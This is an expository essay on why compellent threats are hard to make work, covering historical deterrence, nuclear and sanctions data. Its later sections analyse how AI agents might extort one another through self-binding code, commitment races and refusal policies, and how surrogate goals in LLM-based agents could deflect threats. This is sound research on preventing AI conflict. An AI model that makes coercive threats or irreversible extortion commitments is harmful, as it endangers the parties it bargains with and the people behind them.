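Fearon argues that leaders' expectations affect which cases researchers see. Leaders who make a public challenge and then back down usually suffer for it at home, so those who care little about the issue won't make one if they expect the defender to resist. The remaining challengers are determined, and another threat is unlikely to stop them.

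Suppose 100 firms would like to enter Alice's market. Eighty of them are opportunists that would give up if she answered their plans with a threat. The other 20 are determined, and only 5 of them would give up. If the firms expect her to do nothing, all 100 announce that they are coming. If they know she usually fights, the 80 opportunists keep quiet to avoid an embarrassing retreat:

| | Firms that announce entry | Firms that back down after her threat | Recorded success rate | Firms that stay out in the end |
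|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **They expect no fight** | 100 | 85 | 85% | 85 |
| **They expect a fight** | 20 | 5 | 25% | 85 |

Alice keeps out the same 85 firms with or without a fierce reputation. But the reputation deters 80 of them before she says anything, so her recorded success rate falls from 85 to 25 percent. Someone who saw only the announcements and her replies might wrongly conclude that a fierce reputation makes threats less effective.

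Fearon uses this to explain the dispute over the deterrence cases. Lebow and Stein required evidence that both sides were serious, which left them with the cases in which the challenger was most determined. They were therefore likely to find few successes, even if deterrence generally works. But Fearon does not conclude that Huth and Russett's figure is correct, because the success rate in crises is a poor guide to how well deterrence works overall.

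He compares two German challenges in which the threat that worked was less believable than the one that failed. During a debt dispute with Venezuela in 1902–03, German diplomats did not expect the United States to resist. President Theodore Roosevelt massed ships in the Caribbean and issued veiled warnings, and Germany accepted arbitration, although it was far from clear that Roosevelt would have gone to war. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, reportedly saw about an even chance that Russia would fight for Serbia. When Russia mobilised, German leaders believed it would fight, but they had already accepted that risk and went ahead.

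Fearon's argument also implies that alliances should discourage challenges in general but be associated with failed deterrence once a challenge has come. Huth and Russett found no systematic link between alliances and success in their 1984 data. This result does not show the reversal Fearon predicts, but neither does it support the simpler idea that allies' threats should succeed more often. Signorino and Tarar (2006) later analysed deterrence with a statistical model that accounts for each side's expectations about the other. Many of their findings contradict Huth and Russett's, and they found that increasing a factor can raise the chance of success over one range of values and lower it over another.

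Selection affects the recorded success rate of compellent threats too. The rate rises if threateners stay silent when they expect a refusal, and falls if targets give way before an expected demand arrives.

The amount Alice would lose if her threat failed also matters. Her original threat is worth making if the chance that Bob gives in is above one in nine. If she would lose 1,000 instead of 10 by carrying out the campaign, and she is bound to carry it out, that chance has to be above 93 percent. She will therefore make threats that risk a small loss even when they will probably fail, but make threats that risk a large loss only when they will almost certainly work. A researcher who compared the success rates of the two would learn more about when Alice chooses to make threats than about how hard Bob is to coerce.

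The figures for compellence and deterrence are consistent with compellence being harder, but they allow only a rough comparison because they come from different stages of a dispute. Sechser's cases begin with the first explicit demand, whereas Huth and Russett's begin after an attacker has ignored whatever general deterrence existed. This should make their cases unusually hard for deterrence, but some of their attackers were bluffing and so were easier to deter. The totals alone don't show which effect is larger.

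### Do nuclear weapons help states compel?

In Sechser's data, threats from nuclear powers are not especially persuasive. Using a strict definition of success, Sechser and Fuhrmann find that these threats succeeded in 20 percent of cases, compared with 32 percent for other threats. When only the threatener had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 percent, compared with 33 percent in all other cases.

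The estimated chance of success, adjusted for conventional power, the stakes and other factors, was 29 percent for threats by nuclear states and 41 percent for threats by other states. That difference is not statistically significant, so it is best read as showing no detectable advantage for nuclear states, rather than as evidence that nuclear weapons make threats less likely to succeed. Nuclear states were also about as likely as others to make a show of force (78 percent compared with 74 percent).

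Their explanation is that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to taking things. A government that used them to get back a city or a hostage would destroy what it was demanding. It could threaten to destroy something else, but carrying out that threat would do it enormous political damage, and a state making a demand is seldom fighting for its survival. In the *Pueblo*, *Mayaguez* and Tehran embassy crises, American threats failed to free captives held by much weaker countries, even though releasing them would have done those countries little military harm.

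Other researchers had found the opposite. Beardsley and Asal reported that a state with nuclear weapons tended to win crises against a state without them, and Kroenig reported that the side with the larger arsenal tended to win when both had them. Both studies used the International Crisis Behavior data, which cover international crises in general. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85 percent of the crisis observations in these data contain no coercive threat, and that a state may win by force rather than because its opponent complied. In 1964 American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The data record an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither state had demanded anything of the other.

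Kroenig defended his result on the blog Duck of Minerva, saying that it holds in simple comparisons as well as statistical models and that other scholars have long accepted the crisis data. Both sets of findings can be right, because they measure different things. A state can win a crisis by resisting another state's demand, and nuclear weapons might help it do that without helping it make demands of its own.

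Another post on Duck of Minerva raises the more basic objection that strong states may demand more. Suppose a strong state demands 90 percent of a disputed territory and gets it half the time, while a weak state demands 30 percent and also gets it half the time. Their success rates are equal, but the strong state gains 45 percent of the territory on average and the weak one 15 percent. Sechser and Fuhrmann would miss this advantage unless their measure of the stakes captured it.

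They did test for some kinds of selection. Threats from nuclear states were less likely than others to concern territory or leadership (51 percent against 72 percent), which counts against the idea that these states saved their threats for the most important disputes. A model that estimated both when states make threats and whether the threats work gave much the same result. But sorting demands by subject does not measure how much territory a state asks for, which also matters. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* on the book, Beardsley adds that ambitious states and states in dangerous surroundings are more likely to build nuclear weapons in the first place. Such states may therefore have had harder disputes whatever weapons they held.

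A third position is that most of these studies test threats by states that own nuclear weapons, not threats to use those weapons. Downes and Glaser (2024), in the draft *Compelling with the Bomb?*, looked for demands backed by an explicit or tacit threat to use nuclear weapons and found only ten since 1945. They count three plausible successes: the American threat against Japan in 1945, the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969, and the Cuban missile crisis. Sechser's data exclude the 1945 threat because the United States and Japan were already at war.

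Three out of ten is close to the success rate for all compellent threats under Sechser and Fuhrmann's strict rule, but a different decision on one case would change it by ten percentage points. In the June 2026 version of *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser argue that the balance of nuclear weapons should matter mainly when the threat is a surprise, because a target that could foresee the threat has already taken the weapons into account in deciding to stay in the dispute. Japan could not have done this in 1945, because it did not know that the United States had an atomic bomb.

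### Sanctions that never had to start

Economic sanctions have a poor reputation for much the same reason that strong deterrence can look weak in a crisis. For years, the main data covered only sanctions that governments had imposed, which left out threats that worked without being carried out. The course text *Sanctions Effectiveness* gives a success rate of 34 percent from later editions of the standard collection by Hufbauer and colleagues. Pape reviewed 115 of their cases and accepted only 5 as successes, or 4.3 percent.

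Drezner (2003) argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that such figures understate what sanctions achieve. A target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has good reason to concede when threatened. Most successes should therefore come before sanctions are imposed, and the cases that reach sanctions should mostly involve targets that have already decided to hold out.

Suppose governments threaten sanctions in 100 disputes. In 40 of them, the target gives in to the threat. The other 60 targets suffer sanctions, and 3 of them eventually give in. Imposed sanctions then have a success rate of 5 percent, close to Pape's figure, although coercion worked in 43 of the 100 disputes. The low rate for imposed sanctions does not itself prove that the threats worked, because the rate could have been the same if nobody had given in to a threat. Measuring how often coercion works therefore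 requires counting threats as well as imposed sanctions.

*Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes the expanded version of the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset. According to Morgan and Bapat's project page, this version adds cases from 1945–1970 and 2001–2005 to the original data for 1971–2000, and marks which cases involved a threat. Researchers can therefore follow a dispute from the threat to its outcome, whether or not sanctions ever began.

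Studies using these data suggest that threats work better when the threatened loss is larger. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* reports that Bapat and colleagues found threats of severe sanctions far more effective than threats of milder ones. *Success of Economic Sanctions Threats* finds that threats work much better when the sanctions would cost the target more. It also finds that threats do better relative to imposed sanctions when there is less uncertainty and when leaders would face worse consequences at home for backing down. Both conditions should make it easier for the target to judge the threat before anyone carries it out.

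This contrasts with Sechser's finding that militarily stronger states do no better, but the two results don't contradict each other. The expected cost of a particular sanction is part of the threat, whereas a large army is weak evidence of how much force a government would use over a particular demand. One also can't compare compellence with deterrence by setting the sanctions figures beside Huth and Russett's 59 percent. Threatened and imposed sanctions may both be attempts at compellence, the first before the punishment begins and the second while it continues.

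### Which explanations the data can separate

The proposed explanations for why compellence is hard lead to different predictions, but existing data can test only a few of them. The clearest pattern concerns credibility. In Sechser's data, threats accompanied by a mobilisation or other show of force succeeded in 81 of 162 cases, while those without one succeeded in 6 of 48. This fits the idea that targets may not believe a threat made only in words. But governments may also mobilise over the issues they care about most, and their targets might have known how much they cared even without the mobilisation.

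A newer data set casts doubt on any simple version of this explanation. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox* uses more than 124,000 archival documents to list every compellent mobilisation and verbal threat by American presidents since 1970, and its results call into question the theories that costly signals, reputation or assurances make targets comply. Sechser's data also give little support to the theory that elected leaders make more believable threats because voters would punish them for backing down. Democracies succeeded in 40 percent of cases and other states in 42 percent.

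Fear of further demands is harder to test. Sechser found that threateners who spent more on their military than their targets succeeded in 36 percent of cases, while those who spent less succeeded in 60 percent. His earlier model in *Goliath's Curse* predicts this pattern, because targets in it refuse partly to discourage later demands. But the pattern would also appear if targets doubt a strong state's assurances, if strong states demand more, or if strong states make threats that are less likely to succeed because they lose less by failing. The success rates alone cannot separate these explanations.

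Other mechanisms are hard to test with Sechser's data set. He excludes demands that the target might have misunderstood, so the data can't be used to measure how often compellence fails because a demand was unclear. If unclear demands fail more often, excluding them also makes compellence look easier than it is. He notes that explicit deadlines are rare but does not record which threats had one. More than 90 percent of his cases appeared in the news at the time, so there are few secret demands to compare with public ones to measure the effect of humiliation.

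Loss aversion is similarly hard to test, because every target in the data has to change something it is already doing or give up something it already holds. That leaves no comparison group of targets with nothing to lose. The deterrence cases can't easily serve as one, because an attacker may believe it is recovering territory that was always its own. To test the idea, researchers would need to know both who held the territory and what each government regarded as the status quo.

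## How AI agents could extort one another and when refusal works

The threats in the historical data were made by governments, which can't open their decision-making to a rival and prove what they will do next, but software agents might be able to. Suppose Alice and Bob are now AI agents that run the two firms, with the same payoffs as before. If Alice can show Bob the code that will start the campaign, and prove that she can't change it, she no longer needs a deposit to make her threat believable. But Bob may be able to show her just as convincingly that he won't leave, no matter what she does.

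### How software could bind itself

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) expects AI systems to be much better than people at making commitments, because they could bind themselves by altering their own code. People can rarely make a lifelong commitment at will. When one of Kokotajlo's friends was a toddler, she used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which would have been alarming if she had been able to bind herself to it.

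Game theorists have studied agents that can read each other's code. A classic example is McAfee's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The program cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because the remaining copy would then defect. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni points out that this needs no unusual decision theory, since each program just reads the other and responds to it. Exact matching fails when the two programs differ even trivially, so other versions look for a logical proof that the other program will cooperate.

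Reading an agent's code helps only if that code is what will run and the reader can work out what it will do. An agent built on a neural network consists largely of numbers from which its rules can't be read directly, so publishing them might reveal little about how it will behave. The reader would also need interpretability tools, which analyse what happens inside a network.

An agent could also bind itself by having its own dispositions changed through training, or by handing control to a successor. Schelling's threatener could hire someone whose salary depended on carrying out the threat. An AI agent might instead design its successor to want to carry out the threat, or to follow rules that outsiders can audit. A server that both sides trust could then confirm which successor is in charge.

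DiGiovanni discusses these possibilities in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems. In the model, two agents dispute a resource, such as computing power, a legal settlement or the instructions for an AI they will train together. Each chooses a program, which is a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if they can't agree.

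The model has two phases, divided by the time T at which both agents first know which program the other has committed to. After T, the programs bargain. If their demands are compatible, they split the resource. If not, each agent does what its program specifies, which may mean walking away or starting a fight. One simple program demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually give in, and otherwise fights for at least half.

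Before T, an agent can commit to all or part of a program, open or close a channel through which it learns about the other agent's commitments, or prepare, for instance by thinking longer. An agent that doubts its own judgment could commit only to following a certain decision theory and leave the details to a successor.

DiGiovanni assumes that commitments are fully credible and that neither agent has private information. Only two agents interact at a time, so reputation plays no explicit part, and the model also leaves out the choices of the agents' developers. These assumptions favour commitment, but DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents can read each other's code in full or that they predict each other correctly.

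### Which obstacles to compellence would remain

DiGiovanni's model does not cover Schelling's reasons why compellence is hard, so we can only infer how these tools would affect each one.

The problem of initiative looks like the easiest to remove. A program can commit in advance not to stop, whereas the driver who threatened to ram a parked car could still brake. If Alice installs code that will run the campaign on 1 June unless Bob has left, and proves that nobody can stop it, only Bob can prevent the campaign, by leaving. Similar code would also make her ten-month campaign work as a threat, which it failed to do when she was free to stop. She would still need the money to pay for the campaign, and Bob would have to learn about the code before making a choice he couldn't reverse.

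Software makes it easy to enforce an exact deadline but not to choose the right one. Alice could write the program to extend the deadline as long as Bob is making progress, but then he would have a reason to work slowly.

If a demand is vague, the two agents could agree on a test of compliance that Bob can run in advance. A ban on sales by his present company is easy to test, but he could go on selling through a new one. A ban on competing with Alice covers that case but is much harder to test. Bob could therefore still use salami tactics by looking for gaps in the test's code. A test also would not help much if Alice demanded a result that Bob only partly controls, such as less corruption.

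Assurance could improve a great deal. A program that runs the campaign if Bob stays, and can't run it if he leaves, contains both the threat and the assurance in the same line of code. Making the threat firmer then doesn't weaken the assurance, so the program avoids the dilemma Pauly described.

Alice would find it harder to prove that she won't come back with another demand. Her commitment would have to cover threats she hasn't thought of yet, including threats by her copies, her successors and any other agents that act for her. Montcalm had similar trouble with his allies. With software, exchanging damaging documents in stages may also fail, because Alice can't easily show that the file she hands over is the only copy.

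Verification can also be dangerous. An agent that lets others inspect its code to prove its resolve may also expose its weaknesses. If Bob has to let Alice inspect his systems to prove he has complied, she may find something else to demand.

If the tools worked well, they would make compellence easier and so narrow the gap between it and deterrence. Bob would then be easier to extort, unless he could use the same tools to commit himself to refusing.

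### The refusal condition

A refusal policy is a target's standing rule, fixed in advance, on how often it gives in to threats. Let g be what the threatener gains if the target gives in, and k what she loses by carrying out the threat (the cost written as c in the comparison with promises). If the target gives in with probability q, the threat is worth qg − (1 − q)k to her on average. It does not pay if

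qg − (1 − q)k ≤ 0, which means q ≤ k/(g + k).

For Alice, g is 80 and k is 10, so the limit is 10/(80 + 10), or about 11 percent. This is the same one-in-nine figure as before, but Bob now chooses his chance of giving in and shows it to Alice, who previously had to take it as fixed. At one in nine she would be indifferent, so he should stay slightly below that.

The condition assumes that Alice spends nothing on making a threat. If she had to spend 5 on building and proving her commitment, regardless of how Bob responded, the limit would rise to 15/90, or about 17 percent. Better commitment tools would probably reduce this expense and so lower the limit on how often Bob could give in.

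If k is zero, the limit is also zero, so any chance that Bob gives in makes the threat profitable. Even if he never gives in, Alice loses nothing by trying, so the best he can do is make her indifferent between threatening him and not.

If she benefits from carrying out the threat, no refusal policy can make threatening unprofitable. In the version where the campaign wins her a net 5 while Bob is in the market, making the threat is worth 80q + 5(1 − q) to her, which is positive for every q. Her statement is then a warning, and Bob's best response is to leave.

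The value of k also depends on who is watching, which a model with only two agents leaves out. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that carrying out a threat can make others fear the threatener and believe her next threat, as when a member of the mafia gains authority by punishing someone. The essay suggests, with a lot of uncertainty, that the effect on reputation is bad for the threatener in most cases. But suppose that running the campaign against Bob would frighten other rivals into concessions worth 12 to Alice. Her k would then be −2, and his refusal would no longer deter her.

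### Refusing always, or almost always

If Alice sees that Bob will never give in, her threat is worth −10 to her, so she doesn't make it, and he keeps his 60 without suffering the campaign. A rule of never giving in is also easy to state and check, doesn't encourage other extorters, and can be followed without knowing g or k. The rule must not apply to warnings or ordinary trade, or Bob would ignore a bank's warning that it will repossess his premises if he stops paying the mortgage.

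An agent that always refuses to give in suffers the full damage if someone threatens it anyway. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) proposes giving in often enough to limit the damage, but not often enough to make the threat worthwhile.

Samin takes the idea from Yudkowsky's online novel *Planecrash*, which applies it to the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. A responder who accepts any offer gives the proposer a reason to offer only $1. If he rejects everything below $5, the proposer does best to offer $5, but both get nothing whenever the proposer offers less.

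Samin's rule is to accept a $4 offer with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer keeps $6 if he accepts, so she averages slightly less than the $5 she would get from a fair offer. For the same reason, he accepts a $1 offer with a probability slightly below 5/9. Both probabilities come from the refusal condition, with gains and losses measured from the fair split instead of from being left alone.

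A reader of the post suggested a neater rule, which is to accept an offer with a probability equal to the share of the money offered. This also makes a fair offer the proposer's best choice. But the responder would accept $4 only 40 percent of the time instead of about 83 percent, so rejections waste more money.

Samin also applies the rule to the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A fair result, such as a coin toss to decide who swerves, is worth 2 to each driver. A driver who commits herself to going straight gets 5 if the other swerves and −100 if they crash. The other driver can swerve 97 percent of the time and still leave her with an average of 1.85, less than the 2 she would get from the fair result.

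| Threat or demand | Gain if the target gives in (g) | Loss if the target refuses (k) | Limit on the chance of giving in |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Keeping $9 of the $10** | 4 | 5 | 56% |
| **Keeping $6 of the $10** | 1 | 5 | 83% |
| **Going straight in Chicken** | 3 | 102 | 97% |
| **Alice's campaign** | 80 | 10 | 11% |
| **The same campaign if it cost her 1,000** | 80 | 1,000 | 93% |

The rule does little for Bob in the original example. If he gives in 11 percent of the time and Alice threatens him anyway, he averages −35.6, compared with −40 if he always refuses. If Alice would lose 1,000 by running the campaign, he could give in 92 percent of the time and average −3.2. So the rule helps most when carrying out the threat would be disastrous for the threatener, and least when it would do the threatener little harm. Better technology might make threats of the second kind more common.

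To use the rule, Bob has to convince Alice that he will let chance decide. People may suspect each other of cheating with the dice, but two programs could draw a random number from a source they both trust, which is another possible advantage of inspectable software. If Bob doesn't know g or k, he has to choose a q low enough to be safe for any plausible values. Samin advises a target who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs to refuse outright.

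Readers of Samin's post found another problem with random rejection, which arises when the proposer can make a second offer. Suppose the responder accepts a $9–$1 split half the time and, after rejecting it, considers only fair offers. The proposer can start with $9–$1 and offer $5–$5 if he refuses, averaging $7. Samin suggests that the responder reject every early offer and use the random rule only on the last one. But a proposer may have an honest reason to return with a better offer, such as learning that the goods are worth less than she thought, and the responder may not be able to tell this from a tactic.

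The agents may also disagree about what is fair. Suppose each thinks it deserves $6 of the $10. The proposer offers $4 in good faith, which would leave it with $6. The responder thinks the proposer deserves only $4, so it accepts with a probability just below 4/6. About a third of such deals fail, although neither agent intended to exploit the other. A reader worried that in real-world disputes, which are much more complicated, such a rule could waste almost as much as never giving in.

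Another objection concerns players whose behaviour is fixed, whom Samin calls "stones". He would treat a stone that makes a threat like any other threatener, to avoid giving people a reason to throw stones. A reader replied that a driver obviously should swerve to avoid a boulder rolling down a hill. Samin agreed about natural boulders, but not about those that someone set rolling to influence the driver. This distinction gives an extorter a reason to make a boulder she set rolling look natural.

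### A threatener who doesn't look first

These policies protect Bob only if Alice takes them into account. In 2026, a reader of DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* suggested that smart agents would avoid conflict by following a rule like Samin's. DiGiovanni replied that it may be irrational for Alice to threaten Bob once she knows his policy, but she may have committed herself before learning it or expected a different one.

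The refusal condition shows how sure she would need to be that Bob will refuse before she is deterred. Let w be the probability she assigns to Bob refusing all threats, and suppose that otherwise he gives in. Committing to a threat without checking his policy is worth 80(1 − w) − 10w to her, which is positive as long as w is below 8/9. Suppose 80 percent of agents like Bob are committed to refusing. Of every five she threatens without checking, on average one gives in and gains her 80, while the other four cost her 40 in total. The threats are still profitable, so the refusers suffer them even though their policy would have deterred anyone who checked it.

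Bob therefore has to consider how likely his policy is to influence her. Let m be the probability that refusing all threats stops Alice from making one, and suppose she is sure to threaten him if he is known to give in. A policy of refusing is worth 60m − 40(1 − m) to him and one of giving in is worth 0, so refusing is better if m is above 40 percent. If the campaign would do 1,000 of damage instead of 100, m would have to be above 94 percent, and for 10,000, above 99.4 percent. The case for never giving in therefore weakens as the threatened harm grows, unless Bob can be almost certain that threateners will respond to his policy.

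Samin answers that Bob can disregard the order in which he learned things. If he makes the decision he would have wanted to make in advance, Alice gains nothing by committing early, and agents who understand this won't try. But one reader of Samin's post pointed out that Alice can reason the same way and disregard Bob's refusal. The reader thought targets might still have some advantage, such as their ability to cooperate with each other, but that threateners might have advantages too.

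DiGiovanni made a similar argument in 2023 about the advice to demand a fair share and reject other demands in proportion to their unfairness. The advice works if nearly everyone follows it, or if the other side chooses its best response. Someone who follows it deliberately avoids adapting to the other side's policy, so she can't be confident that the other side will adapt to hers.

The two agents could avoid a clash if one of them looked at the other's program before committing. DiGiovanni, in *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026), explains why each may prefer not to look. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100, and conflict would leave both with nothing. Alice may expect that an agent who looks at her program first probably does so to adapt to it, so she writes a program that demands 80 if Bob looked and 50 if he didn't. If he looks, he gets 20. If he demands 50 without looking, he gets 50 unless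 he has misjudged her program and they clash. He does better not to look as long as he thinks the chance of a clash is below 60 percent.

He could instead commit himself to a program that lowers its demand whenever the other program's demand is incompatible with it. But Alice can write hers to demand more from programs that do this, so the problem returns. They also can't rely on thinking alike, because two agents with the same decision theory may still start from different beliefs, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts in their reasoning.

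For these reasons DiGiovanni rejects the usual assumption that rational agents will reach a Nash equilibrium. To reach one, they would have to predict each other correctly, and here they have a reason not to find out what the other will do. They could learn from each other's past behaviour, but earlier disputes may have had lower stakes, and the agents may have changed their views.

Updateless decision theory doesn't solve the problem either. It can stop an agent from making a commitment that it would have rejected after more thought. But if two updateless agents both ignore what they know about each other's demands, they are in effect playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves, and they can still end up in conflict. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, because more agents would accept fair demands than unfair ones, but objects to treating this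 as guaranteed.

### Commitment races

If the other side will adapt to any commitment it learns about before making its own, each agent has a reason to commit as soon as it can. Kokotajlo calls this a commitment race. The race affects agents that choose actions only for their consequences, regardless of how the present situation arose. He calls such agents "bullies" because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats already in place. Concern for reputation can restrain them, but perhaps not when the stakes are very high.

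One agent commits "first" if the other learns of that commitment before making its own, regardless of which commitment is made earlier. If an agent can work out what another will do by modelling its reasoning, it may respond to a commitment that nobody has announced.

Suppose Alice can bind herself to the threat and Bob can bind himself to refuse it:

| | Bob has bound himself to refuse | Bob waits and responds to what he sees |
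|---|---|---|
| **Alice has bound herself to the threat** | Campaign runs: Alice −10, Bob −40 | Bob leaves: Alice 80, Bob 0 |
| **Alice waits and responds to what she sees** | No threat: Alice 0, Bob 60 | The race is still open |

Suppose Alice and Bob each think there is an even chance that the other is already bound, and each expects to lose the race by waiting. Binding is worth an average of 35 to Alice and 10 to Bob, while waiting is worth 0 to each. So both bind themselves, and Alice ends up with −10 and Bob with −40. Both calculated correctly, but neither the threat nor the refusal can be withdrawn.

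Such a clash is more likely when agents can't quickly verify each other's commitments. DiGiovanni describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource before either can see that the other has done the same. Each could have let its successor withdraw the demand if the two clashed. But others would demand more from an agent known to back down, so each might keep its demand unconditional.

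An agent can also try to slow the race by closing the channel through which it learns about the other's commitments. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice wants to use a sophisticated program that she can't yet commit herself to. Until she can, she closes her channel so that Bob gains nothing by locking in high demands. This is risky because Bob might be closing his channel too.

The race also gives agents a reason to commit before they have thought carefully. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve early to punish bullies heavily. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, which is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, each sees the other's reasonable demand as bullying,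 and they go to war.

The two rules can differ considerably. Suppose Alice and Bob can each gain at most 100. Bob can have his full 100 as long as Alice takes no more than 50, but each unit she takes beyond that reduces his gain by 2. The Nash solution gives her 50 and him 100, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them about 67. If Alice has committed to Kalai–Smorodinsky and Bob to Nash, they can't both get what they consider fair.

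Kokotajlo argues that even systems that would eventually become clever enough to foresee such harm could cause it, because they face pressure to commit before then. All the agents would be better off if everyone learned more first, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest.

Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that AI systems could make firmer and more destructive commitments, might be harder to retaliate against, and might care less about their reputations. He does not claim that disaster is likely, and he is not certain that the problem is big.

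Proposed solutions have run into the same incentives. The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an agent could escape another agent's influence by committing itself before simulating that agent. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might keep a small overlap between the two sides' demands from causing a disaster, which would make races less dangerous without ending them.

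### Do promises escape these problems?

Promises between such agents would avoid some of these problems. If Alice can bind herself to a program that pays Bob 65 when he leaves, he can believe her promise and will accept. He has no reason to avoid learning about her offer, or to commit in advance to refusing all such offers. The farmer and her neighbour could use a similar program to bring in both harvests.

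Some promises can be checked without reading code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments whose breach the other player can detect afterwards by watching what happens. One kind is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. If Alice and Bob could each run a campaign against the other, they might both promise not to, and each would notice if the other broke its promise. Detection would deter a breach only if a penalty followed, such as losing a deposit or future business.

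Safe Pareto improvements are changes to the way agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. Surrogate goals, which redirect threats towards something harmless, are one example. In some settings an efficient algorithm can tell whether such an improvement exists. In others the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known that works in every case. Even agents that could keep any promise might therefore struggle to find one that leaves them all better off.

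Agreeing on the price is the harder problem. DiGiovanni distinguishes bargaining problems, where each side prefers a different deal, from situations where everyone wants the same outcome and only needs assurance that others will do their part. Reading each other's code can provide that assurance, but it doesn't determine who gets the larger share in a bargaining problem. Alice and Bob would both gain from any payment between 60 and 80. But in a commitment race over this promise, she might bind herself to pay at most 61 while he binds himself to accept no less than 79, and they would make no deal.

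Agents from different developers may be especially likely to disagree in this way. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* warns that systems built independently could use different bargaining rules, perhaps ones that nobody deliberately chose. One system might favour the outcome with the largest total gain, and another the most equal outcome.

DiGiovanni also examines a method Yudkowsky proposed for resolving such differences. Each agent starts from the outcome it considers fair and lists fallbacks that are progressively worse for both sides, such as (100, 100), then (98, 99), then (96, 98), where the first number is the agent's own payoff. The agents should then settle somewhere between their two starting points. Neither can gain by claiming too much, because each fallback also gives the other side less than the fair outcome would.

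But an agent that expects its opponent to back down may refuse to take part. It may also fear that the opponent will demand more once both know that failure won't lead to a damaging fight. The opponent could promise not to, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the method, which is harder to verify than a promise to pay 65.

Even so, Alice and Bob lose less when a promise fails than when a threat does. If they can't agree on a payment, she has 0 and he keeps his 60, so they miss a combined gain of 20. If she threatens him and he refuses, they end up with −10 and −40, a combined 110 less than if she had left him alone.

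## Surrogate goals and how language models respond to threats

If Alice threatens Bob despite his refusal policy, he either gives up his business or suffers the campaign. Surrogate goals are a way to make failed threats harmless to him.

Suppose Bob lets an AI agent decide whether he stays in the market. He makes the agent care as much about Alice burning 10 of her own money as about her spending 10 on the campaign. Alice can now tell the agent that she will burn 10 unless Bob leaves, and it will respond as if she had threatened the campaign:

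| What happens | Alice's total | Total the agent acts on | Bob's actual total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The agent gives in and Bob leaves | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent refuses and Alice runs the campaign | −10 | −40 | −40 |
| The agent refuses and Alice burns 10 | −10 | −40 | 60 |

If the agent gives in 80 percent of the time, either threat is worth 62 to Alice on average. Bob averages −8 if she threatens the campaign and 12 if she threatens to burn money. This difference comes entirely from the 20 percent of cases in which the agent refuses, so the surrogate goal would not help Bob if the agent always gave in.

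Tobias Baumann, who introduced the idea in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, accepted that the target can still lose resources to an extorter, who may become more powerful as a result. Baumann aimed to prevent the extremely bad outcomes that can follow when someone carries out a threat, and noted that surrogate goals can be combined with other defences.

Unlike a refusal policy, a surrogate goal doesn't make Alice worse off. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, add that Bob doesn't have to work out whether Alice is likely to threaten him. He would have to do that if he wanted to pay her to leave him alone.

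### Getting Alice to switch

Alice will switch to the harmless threat only if it costs her no more than the campaign and she believes the agent is just as likely to give in to it. If the two threats are equally good for her, Bob also has to give her a small reason to switch.

The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal, so that a cheaper threat works equally well. If burning 9 is as persuasive as a campaign that costs 10, Alice's average rises from 62 to 62.2. Bob could instead make the agent less willing to give in to the campaign. But Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a threatener who ignores the surrogate goal would then face a tougher agent, which Bob may not want.

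Reducing the amount Alice would have to burn makes up for only a small drop in how often she expects the harmless threat to work. If she thinks the agent gives in to it 79 percent of the time instead of 80, she will switch to it only if she has to burn less than about 5.7. If she thinks the agent gives in 77 percent of the time, the harmless threat is worth only 61.6 to her even if she has to burn nothing, so she prefers to threaten the campaign. Bob's departure is worth so much to her that a slightly lower chance of getting it outweighs anything she can save by burning less.

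If the campaign cost her 1,000, she would accept more doubt about whether a harmless threat would work. Suppose the agent gives in to the threat of the campaign 95 percent of the time, which makes that threat worth 26 to her. She would switch to a harmless threat that worked 92 percent of the time if carrying it out required her to burn less than 595.

If the discount is too large, it can attract threats that Bob would not otherwise have faced. Suppose his agent gives in only 8 percent of the time. Alice would then lose 2.8 on average by threatening the campaign, so she does not threaten him. But if she could get the same response by threatening to burn 5, she would gain 1.8 on average, and Bob's average would fall from 60 to 55.2.

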